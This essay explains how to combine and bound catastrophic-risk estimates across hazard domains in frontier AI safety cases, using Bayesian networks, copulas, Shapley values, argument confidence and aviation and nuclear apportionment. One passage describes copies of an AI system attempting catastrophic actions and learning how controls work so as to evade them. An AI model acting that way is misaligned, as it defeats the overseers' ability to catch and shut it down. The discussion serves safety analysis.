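Having more users doesn't reduce the risk from a shared cause. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models financial firms whose AI agents all run on the same underlying model. Suppose each of 100 firms has an agent that fails on 1 day in 100. If the failures are independent, about one agent fails on a typical day. If they all come from the shared model, every agent fails together on 1 day in 100, and adding another 100 firms makes that day worse. Under some assumptions about attackers' costs and gains, a larger group of firms is a more tempting target, so the common failure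 also becomes more likely. The paper's parameters are illustrative, so its mathematics shows how such a system could behave, but not how large the effect is in real markets.

### Conditional probabilities

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which events affect the chances of others. Each event has a table of conditional probabilities, which are its chances given whether the events pointing to it happened.

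Suppose thieves take the model's weights in 1 year out of 100. In a year without a theft, the chance of a catastrophe is 2 in 10,000 in cyber and the same in biology. In a year with a theft, it is 202 in 10,000 in each. The average for each domain is still 4:

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 202 = 4 in 10,000

If theft is the only link between the two domains, the chance that both have a catastrophe in the same year is about 0.04 in 10,000. That is about 26 times as high as it would be for independent hazards, but it barely changes the chance of at least one catastrophe, which falls from 8 to 7.96 in 10,000. The network is more useful after a theft, when the chance of a catastrophe in at least one domain that year rises from the yearly average of 8 in 10,000 to about 400 in 10,000, which is 40 times the overall tolerance.

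Links between steps within one domain can have a much larger effect on the total. An attack usually needs several steps to succeed, and success at one step suggests that the attacker is skilled enough for the next. If each of three steps has a 50% chance of success and they are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. If the first step still has a 50% chance but an attacker who completes one step has a 90% chance at the next, the attack succeeds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 40%, of the time.

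*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to nine types of cyberattack. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the network multiplies the chance of each step given success at the one before. These chances also depend on the hardest benchmark task the attackers' AI model can solve. Because this affects several steps at once, it accounts for some of the connection between them.

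The data came from people's judgment and took a lot of work to collect. For one ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts each made 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, over two rounds. The researchers used a language model to simulate experts for the other scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. A network that joined four domains would also need estimates that span specialities, such as the chance of an outbreak after a cyberattack, and few experts know both fields.

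Leaving out connections inside a domain can make its risk estimate far too low. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) revisits a standard fault tree for a pressure tank, for which earlier researchers had found that assuming independence underestimated the chance of failure. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1 in 100 attempts. Both miss 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 100 if they miss the same attempts. A biology team that wrongly assumed independence could therefore report a risk of 4 in 10,000 when the true risk was as high as 400 in 10,000. Assuming independence between domains hardly affects the total, so a reviewer with limited time should look for connections inside each estimate before those between estimates.

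### Chains of events and missing scenarios

In a chain, one harm makes another possible. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *compound existential risk* gives an example from Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg. The deadliest accident in aviation history was a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to this one, which became so congested that they could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

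Suppose a catastrophic cyberattack disrupts hospitals and laboratories so badly that the chance of a biological catastrophe that year rises to 1 in 20. If the biology team's estimate of 4 in 10,000 considered only years without such an attack, it should be about 4.2 in 10,000 instead. The connection adds little to the total because such cyberattacks are rare. But a year with both catastrophes becomes 125 times as likely as if the two were independent.

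A chain that starts with a more common event can add much more risk. In the earlier table of cyber and biology scenarios, hospital computers fail in 96 years out of 10,000, and 10 people die each time. Suppose that in 1 of every 50 such years, doctors miss an outbreak that they would normally have contained, and it kills more than 1,000 people. That adds about 2 in 10,000 to the true risk, but the sum of the two teams' estimates omits this scenario. The cyber team reasonably leaves it out because a computer failure with 10 deaths is not a catastrophe, and the biology team reasonably leaves it out because working hospitals would have stopped the outbreak.

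The union bound doesn't help here because it covers only the events on the list. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises research on threats to humanity's survival for similarly treating advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as nearly independent and studying each separately.

Harm can also spread from one AI agent to others, which Nagaraj and Lee treat separately from a shared fault. If each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures, one initial failure leads to an average of two in total, including the first. If each causes 0.9, the total is ten. At an average of one or more, a failure can spread through much of the group. An analyst who estimated each agent's risk in isolation would miss the additional failures.

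For rare catastrophes, adding up the individual failure probabilities still gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one occurs (the union bound), even when the hazards are connected, if each estimate is correct. Touzet and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that such simple approaches are invalid because safety is a property of the whole system. But their objection does apply to estimates that ignore the other hazards and to lists of hazards that leave out joint scenarios.

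### Joining estimates with a copula

A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, starts from Sklar's theorem, which for two quantities is:

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

F₁(x) is the chance that one quantity is at most x, F₂(y) is the chance that the other is at most y, and F(x, y) is the chance that both are true. The copula C fully describes how the two quantities are connected, so a developer can keep its teams' separate estimates and try different copulas.

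For two events with chances u and v, the copula C(u, v) can represent the chance that both happen. Independence gives u × v, and the most overlap gives the smaller of u and v. A developer could also mix them, for example with 90% weight on independence and 10% on full overlap. For cyber and biology, at 4 in 10,000 each, the results are:

| Copula | Both (in 10,000 a year) | At least one (in 10,000 a year) |
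|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.0016 | 8.0 |
| 10% full overlap | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Full overlap | 4 | 4 |

Copulas are more useful for amounts of damage than for events that either happen or don't, because they can connect extreme losses more strongly than ordinary ones. But choosing a copula requires data on how often large losses coincide. With 10% overlap, cyber and biological events would coincide once in 25,000 years, so no historical record could show whether 10% was a better figure than 1%. A copula also can't add the missing hospital scenario, because it leaves the separate estimates unchanged.

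When nobody can defend a particular copula, Iskandar calculates the range of results across every connection between the hazards that fits the separate estimates. The method also allows those estimates to be uncertain. If each of the invented model's four risks could be as low as half or as high as double its estimate, the chance of a bad year would be from 2 to 26 in 10,000. In Iskandar's own example, a model of a risk decision, simpler assumptions about dependence gave narrower ranges, so a narrow range may reflect an untested assumption.

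### Dividing the total among connected causes

Developers often want to know how much each domain contributes to the total risk. The four domains contribute 4, 4, 3 and 2 to the expected number of catastrophes per 10,000 years, but there may be no single way to divide up the chance of a bad year, meaning a year with at least one catastrophe. With the most overlap, that chance is 4 in 10,000. Removing any one domain would not change it, because another domain also has a catastrophe in each bad year, so each domain seems to contribute nothing even though together they account for all the risk.

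The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the total by adding the causes one at a time. An analyst notes how much the total rises when each cause joins, repeats this for every possible order, and takes the average:

share of cause i = average over all orders of (total with i added − total just before)

In the example, this amounts to dividing each bad year equally among the domains that had a catastrophe in it. Cyber and biology each get about 1.33 in 10,000, loss of control gets 0.83 and manipulation gets 0.5, for a total of 4 in 10,000.

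*Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) proposes using the Shapley value to divide up the total risk of investments whose risks are connected. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to divide responsibility for an extreme event among the actions of individual AI agents, and lists four of its properties. The shares add up to the total, causes with equal effects get equal shares, a cause with no effect gets nothing, and the shares for a combination of risks are the same combination of the shares for each risk. Only the Shapley value has all four properties, but its answer is unique only for someone who accepts them and has already chosen what counts as a cause and what the situation would be without it.

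*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses Shapley values to explain why AI raises the risk from a type of attack. Suppose AI doubles the number of attempts and triples their chance of success, so expected harm rises from 1 to 6. If the analyst adds the increase in attempts first, it accounts for 1 of the 5 extra units and the higher success rate accounts for 4. If the analyst adds the higher success rate first, it accounts for 2 and the increase in attempts accounts for 3. The Shapley values average the two orders, giving 2 units to attempts and 3 to success.

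The researchers apply the method to logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters. Attempts then account for log 2 / log 6, or 39%, of the increase, and success accounts for 61%. Across the nine types of attack, no factor was consistently the main reason for the change in risk, and the number of attempts per attacker never contributed most. The researchers call their results illustrative, and some of the reported decreases in risk may come from how the language model gave its ranges.

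The method's percentages need careful reading when factors move in opposite directions. If AI doubled one factor and halved another, expected harm would not change, but the method would give shares of 50% and −50%. Logarithms suit factors that multiply within one scenario, not domains whose risks a developer adds together. The ordinary Shapley value works for those domains, but a domain's share is not the amount by which total risk would fall if the developer eliminated that domain's risk. With the most overlap, biology's share is 1.33 in 10,000, yet removing the biological risk entirely would not reduce the number of bad years.

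## How doubts about each argument add up

The total of 13 in 10,000 a year for the invented model is correct only if the four arguments behind it are sound. A team may have tested the wrong ability, overlooked a group of attackers or made an arithmetic mistake. For each domain, the developer therefore needs both the risk estimate and the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect a safety case to include a judgment of how safe the system is and a judgment of how far to trust that assessment. Someone who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are wrong that often. The 95% describes how reliable the forecaster is, and is separate from any probability in the forecast itself.

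### The risk if the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two figures with a formula. If X is a catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of a catastrophe (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe. The reader should then put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

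Suppose each of the invented developer's four arguments is 95% likely to be sound, and an unsound argument means that the risk in that domain is really 1% a year, or 100 in 10,000. The formula gives:

| Hazard domain | Stated risk | Part from a sound argument | Part from doubt | Risk (in 10,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 4 | 3.8 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 4 | 3.8 | 5 | 8.8 |
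| Loss of control | 3 | 2.85 | 5 | 7.85 |
| Large-scale manipulation | 2 | 1.9 | 5 | 6.9 |
| Sum | 13 | 12.35 | 20 | 32.35 |

Doubt alone contributes 20 in 10,000, twice the overall tolerance. It would contribute the same amount if all four teams had stated a risk of zero.

If the four arguments are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. It would be 95% if flaws always occurred together and 80% if no two ever did. In every case, the doubt adds an average of 20 catastrophes per 10,000 years, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A developer can therefore calculate this part of the risk without knowing whether its teams tend to make the same mistakes.

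The assumed risk of 1% matters as much as the 95%. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, for example if the biology team miscounted potential attackers but the safeguards stop nearly all of them. If an unsound argument meant a risk of only 0.1% a year, doubt would add 2 in 10,000 to the annual risk instead of 20. The developer can reduce the added risk by finding better arguments, or by limiting the harm if an argument fails, for instance with monitoring that lets it withdraw the model quickly.

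One objection is that a mistake could just as well have made the stated risk too high. Ord and colleagues reply that when an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher. This reply is weaker when the stated risk is 4 in 10,000, especially if the team chose pessimistic inputs. The developer would need separate reasons to think the risk is as high as 1% when an argument fails.

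*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies similar reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. It suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the collider's safety assessment is wrong, and concludes that this chance makes up most of the ceiling on the risk. The ceiling is valid, but the actual risk would be that high only if every flawed assessment led to disaster. The same method would give the invented AI model a ceiling of about 20% a year. Almost any model's ceiling would be far above the tolerance, so the method can't help a developer tell safe models from dangerous ones.

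### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how common serious mistakes are. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but by one statistical estimate the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so even this is a lower bound on how many are flawed. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives are at stake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying, though many probably didn't affect the conclusions.

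Error rates in medicine and published science are only a rough guide to AI safety cases, but they make it hard to believe a team that claims 99.99% confidence in a new kind of argument.

A developer can examine the doubt more closely by dividing an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

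For the biology team, the theory might be that an AI model's test answers show how much it would help an attacker. The model is the chain from attempted attacks to an outbreak, and the calculation multiplies the team's three limits. If the team is 98% confident in the theory, 98% in the model and 99% in the calculation, its overall confidence is about 95%. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would address only the 1% doubt about the calculation, which is the smallest of the three.

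### The confidence a release would need

For doubt alone to add no more than 10 in 10,000, the developer would need 97.5% confidence in each argument. That would leave no room for the risks the arguments state. If S is the sum of the stated risks and d is the chance that any one argument is unsound, the total is within the tolerance when:

(1 − d) × S + 4 × d × 100 ≤ 10

| Sum of stated risks (in 10,000 a year) | Confidence needed in each argument |
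|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% |
| 6 | 99% |
| 9 | 99.75% |
| 13 | Not achievable |

The model with a stated total of 13 exceeds the tolerance even if every argument is sound. For the other models, the required confidence in each argument rises steeply as the stated total approaches the tolerance. A developer who calls a stated total of 9 acceptable is implicitly claiming to be wrong about each domain less than once in 400 times.

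Few teams could justify such a claim with a single argument, but a second argument for the same conclusion can help. Suppose the cyber team argues both that the model cannot carry out a catastrophic attack and that its safeguards would stop one. If each argument is 95% likely to be sound and they are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. With two such arguments in every domain, doubt would add 1 in 10,000 to the risk instead of 20 in 10,000.

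This estimate depends on the two arguments failing independently. If 1 percentage point of each argument's 5% doubt comes from a shared cause, such as testers who were less skilled than real attackers, the chance that both arguments fail is about 1.2%. Doubt then adds almost 5 in 10,000 to the estimated risk.

Some kinds of argument also deserve more confidence than others. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. An engineer could calculate that a meltdown is very unlikely to produce the necessary arrangement of fuel. Showing that the core doesn't contain enough of the right material is much more convincing, because that doesn't depend on estimating the chances of different accidents.

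### Passing confidence up an argument

A safety case usually has many layers, so its authors need a way to get from confidence in the evidence to confidence in the main claim. An early proposal for AI came from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. They suggest drawing the case as a tree of claims, assigning each claim a probability and combining them with conditional rules, such as:

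P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

Suppose two claims are each 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, both are true about 90% of the time. If the first is 99% likely whenever the second is true, both are true about 94% of the time.

Clymer and colleagues also explain why assuming independence can mislead when many copies of an AI system could each attempt something catastrophic. If 1 in 100 attempts succeeds, that assumption gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But a developer who catches an attempt can shut down every copy. If 50 in 100 attempts are caught, the chance that one succeeds before any is caught is 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. This figure may be too low, because a system that fails without being caught could learn how the controls work and do better next time.

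Barrett and colleagues tested two simpler methods from Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to building safety cases. They applied the methods to a small part of a cyber safety case, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three steps support this claim: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five days, and the model goes offline within one more day. The evidence for these steps and the assumptions that connect them make up seven components.

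The product method multiplies the confidence in each component. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. With illustrative confidence of 60% to 90% in each of seven components, the product is about 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the second method gives a confidence of zero. Under either method, 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% in every component. When the invented developer's stated risks total 6, it needs 99% confidence for each domain, which would require about 99.86% in each of the seven components, and a full safety case has many more components.

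Barrett and colleagues criticise the assumption that the components are independent. The same budget, staff and research may support all three steps, so one shortage could weaken them together. The steps can also compensate for one another. If detection takes longer than planned, the developer can still meet the seven-day deadline by revising the safety case in two days instead of five. Neither method allows for this, or for some steps mattering more than others.

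Barrett and colleagues say that the product method and the sum of doubts both assume independence. This criticism applies fully to the product method but only partly to the sum of doubts, which is the union bound applied to flaws instead of catastrophes. The sum of doubts therefore gives a valid minimum confidence however the flaws are related, but that minimum is often too low to be useful.

Both methods also penalise thoroughness. A team that breaks a vague claim into ten precise ones introduces ten visible doubts, and the calculated confidence may fall even though the argument has improved. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these corrections are subjective and make cases harder to compare. More elaborate methods, such as Bayesian networks, can represent the connections but need more information.

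The initial probabilities are another difficulty. Barrett and colleagues propose getting them from a panel of language models that play the role of experts. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but the estimates can still be wrong. If a developer used the same language models for all four domains, something those models overlook could make all four safety cases look too strong.

Some assessors avoid percentages. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method by Goodenough and colleagues that counts how many of the identified doubts a team has resolved. A case with eight of ten doubts resolved scores 8|10. The score shows progress, but a team can't include it in a sum of risks because it doesn't measure how much confidence each resolved doubt adds.

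The percentages may be most useful for deciding what to work on next. In Barrett and colleagues' example, resolving a doubt about the monitoring raises confidence in the whole claim from 17% to 25%, while resolving a doubt about taking the model offline raises it only to 20%. The developer should probably investigate the monitoring first, even if none of the three percentages is accurate.

### The paradox of the preface

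A developer can have good reason to accept each of its safety cases and still have good reason to doubt that all of them are right. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) describes an author in a similar position, who has good grounds for believing each statement in a new book. But readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author writes in the preface that this one must contain mistakes too. All of these beliefs, including the one in the preface, seem rational, but they can't all be true.

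Makinson tentatively answers that a set of beliefs can be irrational even when each belief in it is rational. On this view, the example shows only that each of the author's beliefs is rational, which is surprising but not paradoxical. He admits the unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change some of these rational beliefs to make the set rational.

In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) takes seriously the possibility that an inconsistent set of beliefs can be rational. He also argues that people who reason with uncertain beliefs can't rely on the rule that accepting each of two statements means accepting both together. He proposes keeping it as a "lossy" rule that loses a calculable amount of certainty with each use. With 95% confidence in each of four arguments, the union bound guarantees only 80% confidence in all four.

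The four safety cases are a mild version of the paradox. The chance that all four are sound is 81%, so the developer should still think this likely. But if it requires 95% confidence before accepting a claim, it can accept each case but not the claim that all four are sound. With 14 independent arguments at 95%, it is more likely than not that at least one is unsound. A developer that makes four new arguments for each of four releases has 16, which puts it in much the same position as the author.

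A mistake in a safety case can have worse consequences than a false statement in a book. The book can still be useful, and its author can correct the statement in the next edition. A developer who releases a model relies on every safety case at once, and one mistake could lead to a catastrophe before anyone corrects it.

The developer can avoid the inconsistency by reporting its confidence in each argument instead of a pass. It can consistently be 95% confident in each of four arguments and 81% confident that all four hold. Even full confidence in all four wouldn't guarantee an acceptable total risk, because the separate limits add up to twice the tolerance.

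A related puzzle is the lottery paradox, which Makinson traces to the philosopher Henry Kyburg. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not to believe that they all will. A safety team that ignores 1,000 scenarios because each has only a 1 in a million chance a year makes the same mistake as someone who concludes that every ticket will lose. Together, those scenarios could add a risk of 10 in 10,000 a year, which is the developer's entire tolerance.

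### Adding uncertain estimates

A team may be unsure how large a risk is even if its argument is sound. Suppose each of the four teams sees a 90% chance that its risk is 2 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 12 in 10,000. The mean for each is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 in 10,000. Means always add, so the mean of the total is 12 in 10,000, whether or not the teams' errors are connected.

Adding the 95th percentiles of separate risks does not generally give the 95th percentile of their total. A 95th percentile is a cautious estimate, with at most a 5% chance that the true value is higher. Here it is 12 for each team, and the four add up to 48. If the errors are independent, the 95th percentile of the total is only 28, because the total reaches 48 only when all four risks are high, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. It would be 48 if all four estimates were too low for the same reason.

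Adding 95th percentiles can also make the total much too small. In the example where each argument is 95% likely to be sound, each team's stated risk is also its 95th percentile, because the true risk has only a 5% chance of being higher. These figures add up to 13 in 10,000. But there is a 19% chance that at least one argument is unsound and the total is over 100 in 10,000. The 95th percentile of the total is about 110, and the mean is 32.35. A developer who added 95th percentiles to be cautious would underestimate even the mean by more than half.

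If the tolerance is a limit on the chance of a catastrophe, the developer should compare the tolerance with the mean of its risk estimate. A risk that is equally likely to be 2 or 12 in 10,000 gives a 7 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe. But a few unlikely, very high values can account for most of the mean, and those are the hardest to estimate, so the developer should also report how much of the mean comes from them.

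### When some estimates are more pessimistic than others

A total can be misleading if some teams give realistic estimates and others give upper bounds. Nuclear analysts could have this problem when they add fires and earthquakes to the risk from equipment failures. Suppose the fire analysts at the invented nuclear plant save time by assuming that any fire destroys everything in the room:

| Cause of core damage | Reported (in a million a year) | Realistic (in a million a year) |
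|---|---|---|
| Power cuts, pipe breaks and shutdowns | 16 | 16 |
| Fires | 60 | 10 |
| Earthquakes | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 106 | 56 |

The reported total is above the benchmark of 100 in a million, and fires seem to be the main problem. With realistic estimates, the plant is well below the benchmark and earthquakes are the largest risk. Managers who relied on the reported figures might spend their money on fire doors instead of strengthening the building against earthquakes.

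Upper bounds are still useful if their total is below the limit, because the true total must also be below it. If their total is above the limit, the result is inconclusive, and the analysts should refine the largest pessimistic estimate first, which here means studying how fires would really spread.

The invented AI developer may have the same problem. Its biology team reached 4 in 10,000 by multiplying three upper limits, so modest pessimism in each could produce a large overstatement. If each limit is twice the most realistic value, the result is eight times too high and the realistic risk is 0.5 in 10,000. Biology would then drop from the joint highest risk of the four domains to the lowest. The sum of the stated risks would fall from 13 to 9.5 in 10,000, which is just within the tolerance before any allowance for doubt.

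Pessimistic assumptions are not a reliable way to offset doubts about the arguments. For example, doubling the assumed number of attackers gives some protection if the team undercounted them, but none against a type of attack it never considered.

### Hazards nobody has listed

The sum for the four domains is only a partial total, because some hazards may belong to none of them. Feakins and colleagues note that it is still unclear which hazardous events a safety case for frontier AI should identify. Their illustrative case covers only two such events. Even if both were fully controlled, ruling out a catastrophe would require a further argument that nothing else could cause one.

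Assurance 2.0 requires developers to state such an argument as a separate claim that the parts cover the whole. The hypothetical developer would then have five arguments. If it were 95% confident that its list was complete, and a missing hazard meant a 1% yearly risk, doubt about this fifth argument would add another 5 in 10,000 to the yearly risk. The chance that all five arguments were sound would be about 77%.

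It is hard to justify confidence that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis one of the most important and failure-prone steps in safety engineering, and Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will inevitably miss some ways to cause harm. Touzet and colleagues add that safety cases don't aim to cover risk scenarios comprehensively. They recommend building a risk model first and using it as evidence in the safety case.

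Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases. This is a good reason not to present risk cases as established practice. But outsiders might still find hazards missing from the safety case, and they have less reason than the developer to overlook them.

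Testing can't fill the gap either, because nobody can test a model's ability to carry out an attack that nobody has imagined. One published template for a cyber safety case therefore relies on monitoring after release to detect new attacks. Barrett and colleagues found this approach circular. A developer that doubts its monitoring has to assess the risk of a new attack going undetected, but it can't estimate that risk without knowing what the attack is. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover whatever the cause. An emergency shutdown or a well-prepared hospital can help against hazards that aren't on any list, although neither provides an estimate of the total risk.

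A developer can also keep part of its tolerance as a reserve for unlisted hazards. If the tolerance is 10 in 10,000 and the reserve is 2, the listed risks may add up to no more than 8. The reserve shows that the total is incomplete and leaves room for small omissions, but it doesn't limit the unlisted risk. If the missing hazards carried a risk of 20 in 10,000, a model whose listed risks added up to 8 would have a total risk of 28, and the developer would still believe the model was within tolerance.

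Past incidents provide some evidence for how large a reserve for unlisted hazards should be. If 3 of a developer's last 20 incidents came from hazards that were not on its list, the developer might assume that unlisted hazards make up 15% of the total risk. If the listed risk were 8, unlisted hazards would then add about 1.4. But most recorded incidents are minor, and the share could be very different for catastrophes.

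The developer also has to decide how to adjust the reserve when someone discovers a new hazard. The discovery is evidence that the list was less complete than the developer thought, so the reserve may need to stay the same size or even grow, rather than shrink by the amount of risk added to the list.

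## Setting an overall tolerance and dividing it among hazards

After estimating a model's total risk, with an allowance for uncertainty, a developer needs a limit to compare it with. The hypothetical developer's overall tolerance is 10 in 10,000 a year. That figure means little until the developer states which harms it covers, over what period and for which people, and whether it applies to one model, one company or the whole industry. The developer can sensibly divide the tolerance among the four domains only after defining it in this way.

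### What a tolerance must specify

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) looked at how industries such as aviation, shipping and nuclear power set limits on risk, and worked out what a limit for AI would have to define. The limit needs a list of the harms it covers. A limit that covers fewer scenarios should be lower, because those scenarios make up a smaller part of the total risk. The limit also needs a rule about which causes count. The legal "but for" test, which counts any harm that would not have happened without the model, would include a huge number of minor contributions. One option is to count only direct effects, which would include an attack by someone who used the model but exclude the hardship of workers who lost their jobs to it.

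The period a limit covers matters for similar reasons. Aviation sets limits per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. A limit per year would suit the business cycle of an AI company, but Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so the harm could fall outside the period. A developer can avoid this by counting the harm in the year the model gave the help, even if the attack happens later.

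Regulators often set one limit for the risk to a single person and another for accidents that kill many people at once. Many limit one person's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. That limit would hardly constrain the invented developer if a catastrophe killed 1,000 people somewhere in the world. With a chance of 10 in 10,000 a year, such a catastrophe causes an average of one death a year among about 8 billion people, so each person's risk is about 1 in 8 billion. If a catastrophe with the same chance killed everyone, each person's risk would be 1 in 1,000 a year, a thousand times the common limit. A tolerance that covers every event with at least 1,000 deaths therefore needs a second, much lower limit for the largest events.

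### Ten models that each meet the limit

Suppose ten models are in use, each with an 8 in 10,000 risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independent of the others. Each model is within the tolerance of 10 in 10,000, but together they would cause an average of 80 catastrophes in 10,000 years. The chance of at least one over ten years is about 7.7%.

Simple addition suits risks that come from the model itself, such as loss of control. It can overcount misuse, because the same attackers can choose among the models. The invented biology team's estimate of 4 in 10,000 assumed 20 groups a year, each with a 1 in 100 chance of getting a workable plan past the safeguards. If ten developers with similar models all made this estimate, the sum would be 40 in 10,000, but they would all be counting the same 20 groups. If the same tricks work on every model or on none, a group gains nothing by trying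 all ten, and the true total is 4 in 10,000. If the safeguards fail independently, a group that tries all ten has a 9.6% chance of getting a plan, and the total is about 38 in 10,000. The industry's total depends heavily on how often a trick that defeats one model also defeats the others, which no developer can find out by testing only its own model.

The choice of unit (model, developer or industry) determines whether anyone has to add these risks up. With a limit per model, a developer gets a new allowance with each release. If it replaces its model every three months and each version uses the full 10 in 10,000, the total for the year is 40 in 10,000. A yearly limit of 10 in 10,000 per developer prevents this, but ten developers could still reach 100 in 10,000 together, and a company could gain a second allowance by splitting in two. A limit for the whole industry would cap the total, but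 no developer can keep to such a limit alone, so a regulator would have to divide it among competitors.

Developers could also take their competitors into account when choosing a baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn that this could backfire. If each developer compares its model with a future in which rivals release similar ones anyway, each can justify a reckless release by expecting the others to be reckless.

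### Limits per reactor and per site

Nuclear regulators have had to choose a unit too. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares risk management in four industries with practice in AI, Behrens and Özcan report that the French limit for core damage is ten times stricter than the American limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. In a country with 50 reactors, the American limit would permit an average of one core-damage accident every 200 years, and the French limit one every 2,000 years.

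People who live near a nuclear site face the risk from every reactor on it. If six reactors each just met the American limit of 1 core damage accident in 10,000 years, the expected number for the site would be 6 in 10,000 years. To keep the whole site to 1 in 10,000 years, each reactor would have to average about 1 in 60,000 years. Analyzing each reactor separately could also miss the risk of an earthquake that damages several at once.

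The unit matters even more for small reactors, because an operator could replace one large reactor with twelve small ones. A limit per reactor would then permit twelve times as many accidents, although each would probably release less radioactive material. American guidance for advanced reactors instead counts events per plant-year, and one plant may contain several reactors.

### How aviation divides its target

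Aircraft designers work with one of the best-known examples of apportionment, the division of an overall tolerance into separate limits. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces it to British regulators' work on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a target for all such accidents together:

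1 in 1,000,000 × 10% = 1 in 10,000,000 per flight-hour

Checking the total would have meant analysing every hazard, which the regulators considered onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, that one or more failures can bring about. Dividing the target equally gave each condition its own limit:

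1 in 10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

*CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, contains the same calculation. EASA says nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total until engineers have analysed all its systems together, and it acknowledges that the figure of about 100 conditions is arbitrary.

If an aircraft had 300 conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be 3 in 10 million, three times the target. The FAA also lets engineers treat a result up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion, which could raise the total to 9 in 10 million. Real aircraft should do better, since many conditions are likely to be well below their limits, but the separate limits alone don't guarantee it.

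The FAA calls a catastrophic failure "extremely improbable" if engineers don't expect it to happen during the combined operating life of all aircraft of that type. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies 60 million hours in total. A failure condition at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would happen 0.06 times on average, so engineers can reasonably not expect it. With 100 such conditions, the fleet would have six catastrophic accidents on average.

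Regulators use a different divisor for small aircraft. For single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds, FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) starts from one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in restricted visibility and attributes a tenth of these accidents to aircraft systems, or one per 100,000 hours. It divides that rate among an assumed ten catastrophic failure conditions, which gives each a limit of 1 in a million per flight-hour. An aeroplane with 40 conditions at that limit would have four times the target rate for systems, so the guidance suggests that complex aeroplanes with considerably more than ten conditions may need lower limits.

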